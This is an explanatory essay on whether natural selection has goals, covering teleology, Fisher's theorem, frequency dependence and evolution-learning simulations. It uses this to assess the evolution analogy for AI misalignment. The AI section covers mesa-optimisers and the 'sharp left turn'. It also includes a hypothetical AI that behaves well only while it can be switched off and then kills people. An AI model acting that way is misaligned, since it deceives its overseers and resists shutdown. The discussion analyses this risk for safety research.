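Felsenstein and English attribute the smoothness of real fitness surfaces to physics. Distant objects usually affect each other only weakly, and Felsenstein observes that moving a pebble in his garden does not rearrange the trees and fences. Similarly, a change to one part of an organism usually leaves most of the rest working. Felsenstein and English leave the question of why the laws of physics are like this to cosmologists.

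The Panda's Thumb's *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (2015) quotes an opponent who accepts that a smoother fitness surface supplies some active information but doubts that it supplies enough to account for biology. The opponent adds, "I do not have a proof of this." The computer scientist Peter Jeavons argues that experience with evolutionary algorithms strengthens the claim that evolutionary mechanisms generally need considerable fine-tuning. Such a need would be a reason to ask why the conditions are suitable, but it wouldn't establish that anybody arranged them.

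The appeal to physics does not work for simulations, because somebody chose their physics. Dembski and Marks are right that the weasel program succeeds because of what its programmer put in, and Altenberg argued that a successful genetic algorithm needs variation operators suited to its problem. But conditions can help a process reach an outcome without anyone specifying that outcome. If all the rain that falls in a valley runs into a lake covering a thousandth of the valley's area, the active information with the lake as the target is log₂ 1,000, or about ten bits, even if nobody intended the water to go there.

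Calculating active information requires a target, and Felsenstein and English note that the mathematics allows any set of points to serve as the target, including the least fit genotypes. After watching Tierra, someone could name its 22-instruction self-copier as the target and find that the simulation was far more likely to produce it than random guessing was. That would measure how much Tierra's rules favoured short self-copiers, but it would not show that Ray had specified this one in advance.

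The objection is stronger when a builder keeps changing the world until it produces a desired result, because the builder is then selecting among worlds. Sharma plans to automate this in Genesis with an experiment on 100 worlds that differ in properties such as diffusion, decay and energy supply. Worlds will reproduce "in proportion to sustained complexity", so sustained complexity is an objective for the worlds even if the agents inside them are not scored. Ray also changed Tierra's rules when he adjusted processor time so that a program's length made no difference, but he did not specify what length the programs should reach.

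## Does natural selection aim at anything?

Dawkins wrote a goal into the weasel program. Nobody did this for plants and animals, yet biologists say that some leaves have hairs to keep insects off and that the heart is for pumping blood. Philosophers call this teleology, the practice of explaining a thing by the purpose it serves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists the zoologist Ernst Mayr's reasons why the practice remains controversial, including that it seems to assume a mind where there is none and to let a future result cause a present trait.

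Biologists can use natural selection to explain why leaves have hairs without appealing to a mind or a future cause. Selection has no goal, because nothing in the process specifies or represents an outcome in advance. It tends to maximise fitness only under certain conditions, although many biologists think it does so generally.

### Past effects and present traits

A plant in the hypothetical meadow grows its hairs before the insects find it, so its own protection can't be what caused them. The protection of earlier plants can:

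1. A mutation gave some ancestor hairy leaves. It did not happen because hairs would be useful.
2. Insects ate less of the hairy plants, which left three surviving offspring on average while smooth plants left two.
3. The offspring inherited the hairs.
4. The same thing happened in every later generation. At these rates, hairy plants go from 20% of the meadow to more than 90% in nine generations.

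Each cause comes before its effect. If all the insects had died out last winter, most of this summer's plants would still have hairs, even though the hairs would no longer protect them from anything.

This explains why hairy plants are common, but a particular plant has hairs because it inherited them from its parent. In *What selection can and cannot explain*, Helgeson (2013) says Sober holds that selection can never explain why an individual has its traits instead of that same individual having different ones. The philosopher Bence Nanay has criticised this view, but Helgeson thinks the criticism doesn't address what Sober claims.

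### Selection of and selection for

A trait can spread without helping its bearers. *From Toys to Games* describes Sober's illustration of this, a child's toy containing balls of various sizes and colours and several platforms with holes that get narrower towards the base. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, the toy selects green balls, but for their size rather than their colour.

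Sober (2008) defines the two terms for organisms in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*. There is selection *of* a trait if individuals that have it are fitter on average than individuals that lack it. There is selection *for* a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. Suppose hairs also make leaves look silvery. Then there is selection of silvery leaves, but selection for hairs that deter insects. A botanist could check this by painting smooth leaves silver and seeing whether insects still eat them.

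Likewise, if the best candidates in a genetic algorithm happen to begin with a 1 that does not affect their score, there is selection of strings that begin with 1 but no selection for beginning with 1.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that when two traits always occur together, nothing in nature could make it true that selection was for one and not the other. In his view, this would take either a mind that chose between the traits or a law about which traits are fitter. Nature has no such mind, and Fodor thought biology has no such laws because, for example, being big is not in general better than being small.

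Sober replies that the toy has no mind either, yet it selects for size because of the width of its holes. He also thinks that biology has laws of the kind Fodor wanted, provided they refer to the environment. One is Fisher's account of sex ratios. If mating is random and sons take as many resources to raise as daughters, there will be selection for producing equal numbers of each over producing more daughters. Sober's reply seems right, since the botanist could use silver paint to separate two traits that always occur together in the meadow, and the result would not depend on anyone's intentions.

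### What the heart is for

The heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only pumping is its function. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that functions differ from other effects in this way: the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there. This account is called aetiological because it defines a function by how the thing came to be there. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, writes that much of the later literature has in effect refined Wright's idea.

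Wright intended his definition to cover artefacts as well as organs. *Function and Teleology* gives the example of windscreen wipers, which are on a car because they remove water and the manufacturer wanted them to. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood and selection favoured animals that had them.

The definition is too broad. In Christopher Boorse's 1976 counterexample, a hose in a laboratory leaks chlorine gas, which knocks out the scientist who was about to repair it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas comes from the leak, but releasing gas is not the leak's function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid this problem by requiring a history of natural selection. On their view, a heart's function is whatever earlier hearts did that led to selection for them, and the leak has no function because it has no ancestors.

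Their account also makes sense of malfunction. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, stresses that a device can't always perform its proper function. A heart that can't pump is still for pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did.

Critics point out that William Harvey identified the heart's function in the seventeenth century, long before anyone knew of natural selection. Millikan answers that she is defining a theoretical term of modern biology, not describing what Harvey had in mind. A more practical difficulty is that what a trait is useful for can change. Feathers may have spread first because they attracted mates, and later because they kept animals warm or helped them fly. Godfrey-Smith has therefore proposed counting only recent selection.

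Cummins argued in *Functional analysis* (1975) that a thing's function explains how a larger system manages to do something, not why the thing is there. The heart's function is to pump because pumping contributes to the body's capacity to deliver oxygen, just as a piston contributes to a car's capacity to carry people. This analysis doesn't depend on history, so a biologist can apply it to a fossil without knowing why its parts were selected.

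Neither account requires foresight, but they differ over a heart with a hole in it that can't circulate enough blood. For Millikan, the heart has a function that it fails to perform, while for Cummins it lacks that function. Cummins's account also allows a part to have a function in causing disease or death, which some critics consider too permissive. Many philosophers accept both accounts because explaining why animals have hearts is different from explaining how the body delivers oxygen.

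### Fisher's fundamental theorem

Selection could have no goal and still push in a consistent direction, as gravity does with water. Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", published in 1930, seems to give such a direction. Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, restates it as an equality between the part of the change in mean fitness that is due to selection and the additive genetic variance in fitness. If time runs in separate generations, the formula is

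change in w̄ due to selection = σ²ₐ / w̄

To find the additive genetic variance, σ²ₐ, a geneticist assigns each gene a fixed contribution to w, choosing the contributions that best fit the actual values. The sum of the contributions from an organism's genes is its predicted w, and σ²ₐ is the variance of these predictions. The plants in the meadow reproduce asexually, so σ²ₐ is just the variance of w, which is 0.8 × 0.2 × 1² = 0.16. The theorem then gives a rise in the mean of 0.16/2.2, or about 0.07, which matches the actual rise from 2.20 to 2.27.

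A variance can't be negative, so the theorem seems to guarantee that mean fitness never falls. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, explains that this holds in simple models with the following conditions:

- Fitness depends on genes at a single position, or locus.
- Mating is random.
- The types differ only in survival.
- A type's fitness does not depend on how common it is.

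Without these conditions, mean fitness can fall, as it does in a two-locus model that the statistician Patrick Moran described in 1964. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes, so a gene that helped a parent can harm offspring that inherit it alongside different genes.

George Price suggested in 1972 that Fisher's fundamental theorem covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that would occur if genes became more or less common while each gene's contribution to fitness stayed the same. Read this way, the theorem is exactly true under much weaker conditions. According to Grafen, it makes no assumptions about who mates with whom or how genes interact. It does require that there is no mutation, and that all the genes follow Mendel's rules and have the same pattern of inheritance.

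In Grafen's example, three genetic types make up 20%, 40% and 40% of the population and leave 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 offspring respectively. The mean number of offspring is 1.0, and the part of its change due to selection is +0.0114. But the mean rises by 0.0074 if the organisms mate at random and by 0.0220 if they fertilise themselves, because the two mating systems combine the same genes differently.

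### Fitter defectors and lower mean fitness

Mean fitness can fall even without sex or mutation. Suppose that asexual organisms meet in random pairs, and that each is either a cooperator or a defector. The number of offspring depends on the pair:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 3 | 0 |
| Defector | 5 | 1 |

If p is the share of cooperators, a cooperator's expected number of offspring is 3p and a defector's is 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. The defector's expected number is higher by 1 + p, which is positive for every p. The population's mean fitness is 1 + 3p − p².

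| Share of cooperators | w of a cooperator | w of a defector | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 75% | 2.25 | 4 | 2.69 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 2 | 1.69 |
| Nearly 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If defectors start as 1% of the population, they are the majority after nine generations and 97% after 12. Mean fitness falls in every generation. Defectors always leave more offspring than cooperators, but each extra defector reduces the number of offspring everyone else can expect. This is frequency-dependent selection, as with the salamanders that birds hunt by colour.

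Fisher's theorem still holds here. When half the population are cooperators, the variance of w is 0.5625, and dividing it by the mean of 2.25 gives a rise of 0.25. In the next generation, a third are cooperators. If each type still had its old fitness, the mean would be 2.50, which is 0.25 higher. But partners are now more likely to be defectors, so a cooperator's fitness has dropped to 1 and a defector's to 2.33. This lowers the mean by 0.61, so overall it falls from 2.25 to 1.89.

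Grafen and Birch disagree about whether the fall of 0.61 is also an effect of selection. Grafen says it isn't, because selection acts on the circumstances of the moment, without foresight, and the changes in fitness come afterwards. He compares the 0.25 to Darwin's claim that selection is an improving process. Birch replies that selection made the defectors more common, which made everyone less fit, so selection caused the fall too. He also considers the philosopher Samir Okasha's suggestion that the theorem describes selection acting in a constant environment. If the environment includes the mix of genetic types, selection can't leave it constant, because selection works by changing that mix.

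Grafen's measure is useful for calculating how strongly selection is acting at a given time. But Birch's point matters more to whether selection aims at high mean fitness, because the overall effect of the defectors' success is to reduce mean fitness. Grafen leaves out later effects because selection has no foresight, which is also a reason to deny that it has an aim. The writer Kaj Sotala similarly argues that genetic fitness measures the strength of selection and is not its target.

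### Survival of the flattest and evolution to extinction

Mutation can also stop the type with the most offspring from winning if mutations are frequent enough, as in the earlier example of "survival of the flattest". Suppose the "sharp" type leaves three offspring and the "flat" type leaves two. Every mutation is fatal to the sharp type, but only a fifth are fatal to the flat type, and the rest have no effect on it. If m is the chance that an offspring has a mutation, the sharp type grows by a factor of 3(1 − m) per generation and the flat type by 2(1 − m/5).

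| Chance of a mutation | Growth of the sharp type | Growth of the flat type |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.70 | 1.96 |
| 38% | 1.86 | 1.85 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.80 |

Above about 38%, the flat type takes over, although it has fewer offspring. Claus Wilke and colleagues demonstrated this effect in Avida in 2001. Programs that had evolved at a high mutation rate copied themselves more slowly than programs that had evolved at a low one, but could displace them when both mutated at the high rate.

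A defender of maximisation can reply that fitness should count only surviving offspring. The flat type then has the higher fitness at high mutation rates, so selection does favour the fitter type. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't account for the defectors, whose spread lowers mean fitness even when every offspring survives.

If every number of offspring in the table of pairs is a fifth lower, a population made up only of cooperators still grows, because each leaves 2.4 offspring. Defectors are still fitter than cooperators at every stage, so they take over. But two defectors paired together leave only 0.8 offspring each, so the population starts to shrink once fewer than about 9% of its members are cooperators, and it eventually dies out.

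Biologists call this evolutionary suicide. Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer observed something similar in 2003 in *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium whose cells gather to form spores when they starve. Some strains that formed few spores by themselves did better than cooperative strains when mixed with them. In some experiments, these cheaters spread until the whole population collapsed.

### Does each organism maximise its own fitness?

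Ecologists usually mean something else when they say that selection maximises fitness. They predict an animal's behaviour by asking what it would do if it were trying to have as many offspring as possible. Birch therefore distinguishes four claims, according to whether they concern the population's mean or each individual, and whether they concern a stable equilibrium or the direction of change:

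| | At a stable equilibrium | When the population is changing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | The mean is as high as it can be | Selection pushes the mean upwards |
| Individual fitness | Every organism has the fittest trait available to it | Selection pushes the population towards that state |

The defectors are a counterexample to both claims about the mean. They fit the claims about individuals, because in a population of defectors each organism leaves one offspring, while a lone cooperator would leave none. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

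A Nash equilibrium can also contain a mixture of types. Grafen's example is the hawk–dove game, in which animals compete for a resource. Hawks fight for it, while Doves share it with other Doves and give way to Hawks. In this example, two Doves leave 6.25 offspring each and two Hawks leave 3.75 each. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk leaves 7.5 and the Dove 5. The population settles at half Hawks and half Doves, where both types average 5.625 offspring. No animal would do better by switching, though all would do better if they were all Doves.

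Alan Grafen's "formal Darwinism" project tries to give the claims about individuals a mathematical basis. He connects the Price equation with the methods that economists use to describe a person choosing the best option. Birch sets out the main results:

- If every organism has the best trait available, there are no differences in fitness for selection to act on, and no available newcomer would spread. The converse also holds.
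- If all organisms fall equally short of the best trait, nothing changes for now, but a better trait would spread if it appeared.
- If organisms differ in fitness, each gene's frequency changes according to how the gene covaries with fitness.

These results assume that there is no mutation, that inheritance is fair (no gene gets into more than its share of eggs or sperm), and that all organisms face the same environment. The first version, from 2002, also excluded social interactions and frequency dependence. In 2006 Grafen extended the results to social interactions by replacing an organism's own reproduction with its inclusive fitness, which also counts its effects on relatives' reproduction. According to Birch, the work on frequency dependence is still largely unfinished. One proposal is to treat what the other organisms do as part of the environment. Defecting would then be the best choice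 in any of the populations above.

Birch accepts the mathematics but argues that it doesn't establish either claim about individuals. His main example is sickle-cell anaemia. Where malaria is common, it is best to have one copy of the sickle-cell gene, which gives some resistance to malaria. People with two copies have the anaemia, and people with none lack the resistance.

If everyone in a population had exactly one copy of the gene, everyone would have the best trait and selection would have nothing to act on. Yet on average a quarter of their children would have two copies and another quarter would have none, so the population would not be at equilibrium. In real populations, the gene settles at a stable frequency at which many people lack the best trait. Everyone having the best trait is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable equilibrium.

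The game theorist Peter Hammerstein compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. Given enough time, a mutation might arise that gives malaria resistance without anaemia, and the population would move on. Birch thinks this idea is sound if the environment stays the same for long enough and suitable mutations occur. But Grafen can't use it to defend his results, because they assume no mutation.

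Another problem for the claim about the direction of change is that a population need not approach any final state. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, each type beats one rival and loses to another, so the types can replace one another in a cycle indefinitely. Grafen's results hold throughout such a cycle and do not rule it out.

Birch recommends giving up the search for a universal principle and asking instead which conditions lead to well-adapted organisms. If a trait is close to the best available, biologists can infer that such conditions probably held in its past, then look for independent evidence of them. Ecologists could keep most of their predictions, but they would have to justify assuming maximisation for each trait.

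### Treating organisms as agents

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha asks when it is legitimate to describe evolution in terms of agents with goals. He distinguishes between treating the organism as the agent and treating natural selection itself as the agent. A biologist does the first when saying that a bird "wants" to protect its eggs. The second often involves describing natural selection as Mother Nature, who chooses the best designs.

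Okasha defends the first habit when an organism's evolved traits work together towards a single overall goal, usually its own survival and reproduction. He calls this condition unity of purpose. A bird's wings, eyesight and nesting behaviour generally meet it, so it is useful to ask what the bird would do if it were trying to leave many offspring, even if the bird has no idea of fitness. Okasha is much more critical of the second habit, because selection often leads to outcomes that someone with the supposed goal would not have chosen.

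The difference matters in the case of the cooperators and defectors. We correctly predict that defectors will take over if we imagine that each organism is trying to maximise its own number of offspring, but we wrongly predict that cooperators will take over if we imagine that selection is trying to maximise the population's mean fitness.

Even an organism can lack unity of purpose. House mice sometimes carry a group of genes called the t-haplotype, which disables sperm that do not contain it, so a male with one copy can pass it to about nine in ten of his offspring. But embryos with two copies often die, and the males that survive are sterile. The t-haplotype can spread even though it harms the mice that carry it, and no single goal of the mouse explains both its healthy organs and the damage to its sperm.

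## Did evolution have an objective that humans failed to adopt?

Many people who worry about advanced AI treat human evolution as a warning. In outline, they argue:

1. Evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not try to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness. They use contraception, for example.
3. Therefore an AI that developers train for some objective may not pursue that objective either.

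Inclusive fitness also counts relatives' reproduction. An animal that gives up one offspring so that its sister can raise three more may therefore increase its inclusive fitness, because the sister carries many of the same genes.

The first premise is hard to defend if natural selection has no goal, because humans can't have failed to adopt an objective that never existed. But some versions of the argument don't need that premise.

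### The evolution analogy

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the argument much of its vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). A "base optimiser" is a process, such as training, that searches for systems that do well on a base objective. If the system it finds itself searches for ways to reach a goal, that system is a "mesa-optimiser", and its goal may differ from the base objective. "Inner alignment" is the problem of making the mesa-optimiser's goal match the base objective. In the analogy, evolution is the base optimiser and humans are the mesa-optimisers.

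Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, calls inclusive fitness an "outer loss function" in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). (A loss function is a number that training is meant to reduce.) He writes that humans broke with it long after they took up farming, when a rapid burst of technology produced contraception, among other things.

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, tells a similar story in a passage quoted in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and they couldn't have reasoned about genes. Their human descendants can, but instead of eating and mating for the sake of their genes, "they invent condoms". Soares expects AI to take a similar "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*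 (2022), he adds that human values are far more complex and fragile than genetic fitness, and so harder to transmit. Developers may well fail to instil them in AI if evolution failed to instil the simpler aim of fitness in humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the case again in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, using sucralose as one example. Our ancestors did better if they liked sweet food, because it contained energy. People still like sweetness, and they have invented a sweetener with almost no energy. This example works even if evolution had no objective.

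Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes a different part of the analogy, the leap in abilities. He attributes the human leap to culture. Most of what other animals learn is lost when they die, whereas people began to pass on their knowledge. He argues that AI training has no comparable barrier to remove. Even if he is right, an AI could still acquire the wrong goals gradually.

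### Breeding light moths

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala rejects the first premise. He imagines breeding moths and preferring light ones. One gene affects their colour and comes in two variants, or alleles, B1 for light and B2 for dark. Of his 100 moths, 36 have two copies of B1, 48 have one of each and 16 have two copies of B2. He breeds every moth that looks light enough, and each contributes 100 sperm or eggs, with one allele in each.

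| Type | Moths | Moths that breed | B1 copies passed on | B2 copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1B1 | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| B1B2 | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| B2B2 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The population began with 120 copies of B1 and 80 of B2. The fitness of B1 is therefore 5,400/120 = 45, and that of B2 is 2,600/80 = 32.5. B1's share of the alleles rises from 60% to 67.5%.

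Sotala thinks it would be strange to call this optimising for fitness. The breeder wants light moths, and the two numbers measure how strongly he favours light over dark. Whatever he selects for ends up with the higher fitness, so if his taste changed and he applied the same rule in reverse, B1 would have a fitness of 30 and B2 of 42.5.

The averages support his point more strongly than his own argument does. The mean fitness across both alleles is 8,000/200 = 40, and it would have been 50 if the breeder had let all 100 moths breed. Someone who wanted fit moths would not have stopped a fifth of them from breeding.

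*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. That would explain why one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

*Trait-centered vs fitness-centered definitions* compares definitions of selection that require a trait to affect reproduction with definitions that refer to fitness itself. It favours the first kind because selection can act in opposite directions on traits that occur together. Suppose leaf hairs deter insects, which adds half an offspring, but also make the leaf silvery, which attracts deer and subtracts half an offspring. Hairy plants then have the same w as smooth ones, so comparing their fitness shows no selection, even though there is selection for hairs and against silveriness.

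### Does survival follow colour, or colour survival?

Sotala says that the mathematics is the same whether a breeder or birds remove the moths. Most peppered moths in England were once light, which hid them from birds. When soot blackened some cities, dark moths became common there, and when the air cleared, the light ones returned. In his view, the target of selection was light coloring, then dark, then light again, and never fitness.

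The main reply in the comments on Sotala's post accepts this history but denies that birds and breeders are equivalent, because cause and effect run in opposite directions. The breeder could pick a colour at random and then arrange for moths of that colour to reproduce. In nature, chance sets the environment, and the favoured colour depends on which moths survive and reproduce in it. Survival and reproduction are therefore closer to being the target than any colour is.

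This reply seems correct but incomplete. If soot fell on the breeder's shed, he would still choose light moths, whereas selection by birds would start to favour dark ones. A rule such as "dark on soot, light on clean bark" describes natural selection better than either colour alone. Extending the rule to cover climate, food, mates and everything else that matters would eventually turn it into "whatever leaves more copies here".

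Selecting for fitness and selecting for suitable traits are two descriptions of the same births and deaths, so evolution could not have selected for fitness itself instead of for hunger, lust and camouflage. Reproduction is the best candidate for a target, but that doesn't make it a goal, since nothing in the process corresponds to a breeder's wish for light moths.

Sotala and the commenter also disagree about whether evolution resembles the training of AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go. The commenter points out that a tactic might win games early in training, when opponents are weak, and stop winning once they have learned to defend against it. Changes in which traits are favoured therefore don't distinguish evolution from machine learning. Sotala replies with the example of bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote. Selection favours making the toxin while other bacteria are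 vulnerable, but opposes it once they are all immune and making it wastes energy. He compares this to rewarding AlphaGo first for winning and later for losing.

The bacteria look more like the commenter's example, though. Making the toxin corresponds to the tactic, and leaving copies corresponds to winning. Sotala anticipates this answer and says that rewards for winning consistently push AlphaGo's "mind" towards one goal, while evolution gave humans many motives, some only loosely connected to having children. The commenter suspects that AlphaGo also has many separate drives that suit different situations in Go. Both agree that humans have such a mixture, so their disagreement is about AlphaGo, and neither offers evidence of what happens inside it.

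### Contraception and sperm banks

Sotala also questions the second premise. Foragers limited their families long before modern contraception, including by infanticide. He quotes an anthropology book reporting that Ayoreo foragers in Bolivia killed 54 of 141 newborns in one period of fieldwork, and that the Ache of Paraguay disposed of about a fifth of their children. Foragers have fewer children than farmers because children are a burden to them, whereas farmers can use children as workers. Sotala concludes that people evolved a mixture of desires, including a desire for children, rather than a simple urge to reproduce that contraception later thwarted. People weigh these desires differently in different circumstances. In a 2022 study he cites, 78% of people either had children or wanted them.

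The writer Gwern objects in the comments that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and uses a lot of energy. He also asks why so few men donate sperm. Some donors have hundreds of children, and only an unusual desire for offspring sets them apart. Another commenter estimates that sending a donation costs about $125 and leads to pregnancy about 10% of the time, or roughly $1,250 per pregnancy. A man who wanted to spread his genes would have few better options. Men can work this out without evolving an instinct for it, yet most don't donate.

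Sotala answers that our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection could not have favoured using them. This explains the behaviour, but it concedes the point Gwern's argument needs, which is that selection produced desires that led to children in the old environment but don't lead people to use an easy way of having children in the new one.

The evidence on infanticide counts against Yudkowsky's story of a sudden break caused by technology, but it doesn't show that people pursue genetic fitness, and Sotala doesn't claim that they do.

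### What both sides accept

After the first round of replies, Sotala separated two arguments that he thought people often confuse.

- **Weaker:** a drive goes on producing behaviour even when the behaviour no longer has the effects that led to its selection. An AI that carries out a goal in one context may therefore not carry out the same intended goal in a sufficiently different one.
- **Stronger:** humans now do things completely divorced from what evolution selected them for, so we have strong reason to expect an AI's behaviour to become practically unrecognisable.

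He accepts the weaker argument and says his post was never relevant to it. His critic replies that the weaker argument is enough by itself for a very sharp left turn.

They still disagree about how much behaviour can change while drives stay the same. The critic distinguishes specific drives, such as the one behind blinking, from abstract ones such as curiosity, altruism and fear of death. An abstract drive leaves people to reason out what to do, so their actions can change abruptly when the facts change. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but then, in an instant by evolutionary standards, people built international organisations, manufactured vaccines and eradicated smallpox without any new drive.

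Sotala finds the example reassuring. Our distant ancestors also hated disease, and they might have cheered if they had heard about the end of smallpox. If an AI extended its drives to new situations in this way, we would generally be happy with the result.

That depends on the AI having drives we would recognise and share. His critic had already described a hypothetical AI without such drives, which wants to make tiny metal squiggles. It pleases people while they can switch it off, because being switched off would stop it from making squiggles. Once they can't, it kills them and makes squiggles. Its drive is the same throughout. Human history doesn't rule out such a system, but it also doesn't show that training tends to produce one. The weaker argument in Sotala's distinction shows that divergence is possible but leaves its size open.

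### Are humans a failure or a success?

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell draws the opposite conclusion from the analogy. He argues that if evolution's objective is to make copies of genes, humans have been an enormous success. On a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000.

Cannell defends this view in the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* against a writer who uses the name TekhneMakre. TekhneMakre argues that individuals often choose to leave fewer copies of their genes than they could. Many avoid pregnancy although they could raise a child, and few would like a future in which everyone was a copy of themselves. Cannell replies that most individuals of many species leave no offspring. Evolution works by running many experiments, and it makes no difference whether an individual fails because it died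 young or chose not to reproduce. In his view the whole species is what counts, and human brains have changed the world for 10,000 years in ways that greatly increased the number of humans.

However, the total depends on what we count, as *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled, points out. Bacteria come out ahead if we count individuals, and trees if we measure total mass. Humans seem to come out ahead if we compare them with other apes, but nothing about natural selection makes that the right comparison.

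A species' total population is also a poor guide to what selection acted on. Genes spread among our ancestors because their carriers left more copies than other members of the same population, and that can happen while the population shrinks, as it did with the cooperators and defectors. The existence of eight billion people is evidence that human abilities are powerful. TekhneMakre similarly argues that people develop technology for their own reasons, that technology gives them power, and that a larger population is, for now, a side effect.

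Cannell objects to the qualifier "for now". He says that only the historical record counts as evidence, and that predicting humans will abandon their genes assumes the conclusion. TekhneMakre replies that what people want is already part of the record, and that some people openly hope to end human reliance on DNA. This is a fair reply, but a few people's hopes are weak evidence about what humanity will do.

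Even if we accept Cannell's measure, his comfort about AI depends partly on there being many AI systems. A population can do well by a standard that nearly all its members ignore, because their different aims partly cancel out, so he expects a world with many AI systems to be safer than a world with one. He compares a single system taking over to a medieval person suddenly ruling the world by magic, and he gives that person's world a 50% to 90% chance of still doing reasonably well by genetic fitness. But having many systems helps only if their errors also differ. Many copies of one AI model could all go wrong together, just as all the members of a type can have a bad year at once.

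### Which versions need an objective?

During the dialogue, TekhneMakre stops saying that humans are misaligned with evolution, because evolution doesn't plan or care about the long-run future and so has no values for humans to violate. He proposes two terms instead. An agent is "values-misaligned" if another agent made it and it tramples on its maker's goals. It is "selection-misaligned" if a powerful process selected it for X and it tries to achieve something that doesn't look like X. Humans can be selection-misaligned with evolution, but not values-misaligned.

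With this distinction, we can sort the arguments by what they assume:

| Argument | Must evolution have had an objective? | What else does it need? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans betrayed evolution's goal, so AI may betray ours | Yes | Humans once served that goal |
| Humans are a success by evolution's standard, so AI probably will be by ours | Yes | The standard is the number of gene copies |
| Selection for one thing can produce an agent that pursues another | No | A selection criterion steady enough to name |
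| Selected drives can have different effects in a new environment | No | A change that separates the drive from its old effects |
| AI will by default diverge catastrophically | No | Evidence of how large the divergence will be |

Sotala's objection defeats the first argument. It also weakens the second, Cannell's, which relies more heavily on evolution having an objective than Soares's warning does. The third holds if "leaving more copies" is a clear enough description of what selection favoured, which the reply about the moths makes plausible. The fourth doesn't depend even on that description. Sucralose is an example of it, as is a moth whose colour is wrong for a newly sooty wood. The last argument needs evidence about AI systems, because we can't learn from a single species how often selected drives go badly wrong, or by how much.

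Two differences between evolution and training make the analogy less alarming. First, Sotala stresses that developers can keep the selection criterion constant. He therefore expects an AI trained only to care about human well-being to hold on to that aim better than humans hold on to any single desire. Second, evolution could not have given apes an explicit desire for genetic fitness, because they had no such concept, but developers can train a system that already understands what they want.

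Neither difference removes the problem. A constant criterion can still reward two drives equally until the environment changes, as it would with the squiggle-maker. An agent can also understand an aim without adopting it. People have understood genetic fitness for decades, and hardly any have made it a goal.

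## Is a reward function an external objective or a product of selection?

A reward function can be an external objective or a product of selection. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and an update rule makes well-rewarded actions more likely. A person usually writes the reward function. Animals also learn from rewards, such as the taste of sugar, but selection produced those rewards. In several simulations, selection likewise shapes the reward function, which then shapes what each agent learns.

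### Agents that inherit their rewards

David Ackley and Michael Littman built an influential early model of this kind in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991). Their agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to shelter in. Each agent has two small neural networks. The action network turns what the agent senses into a move, and the evaluation network turns the same information into a number that rates how good the situation is.

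A learning rule makes a move more likely in similar circumstances if the evaluation rises after it, and less likely if the evaluation falls. The change in the evaluation therefore acts as the reward. Learning changes the action network, but the evaluation network stays fixed from birth, and children inherit it with mutations.

The agents aren't told that carnivores are dangerous. An agent whose evaluation network gives high numbers near carnivores will learn to approach them, and will probably die before it has many children. Selection therefore acts on the evaluation networks through their effect on w, although the learning rule doesn't refer to survival or reproduction.

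Ackley and Littman reported that populations with both evolution and learning outlived the others, but they gave no learning rates or statistical tests. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the model and ran 4,000 trials of each version. A trial ended when every agent had died or after 2,000 steps.

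| Version | Mean survival of the population, in steps | Trials with survivors at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 12% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 9% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2% |

Learning and evolution together did best, as in the original, but inheritance added only about 60 steps to what learning achieved alone. Evolution without learning did worse than moving at random. Selection had little time to work in 2,000 steps, so these trials are weak evidence about which evaluations would evolve in the long run. The design of the agents mattered more than inheritance. When the researchers replaced the networks with short lists of if–then rules, learning alone kept populations alive for 1,149 steps, longer than networks with both learning and evolution.

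Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe each agent as maximising its expected survival, but their learning equations use only the direction in which the evaluation changed. The researchers measure survival, and it affects which evaluation networks reach the next generation, but an agent with a bad evaluation network will learn behaviour that kills it.

### The reward that produces the most fitness

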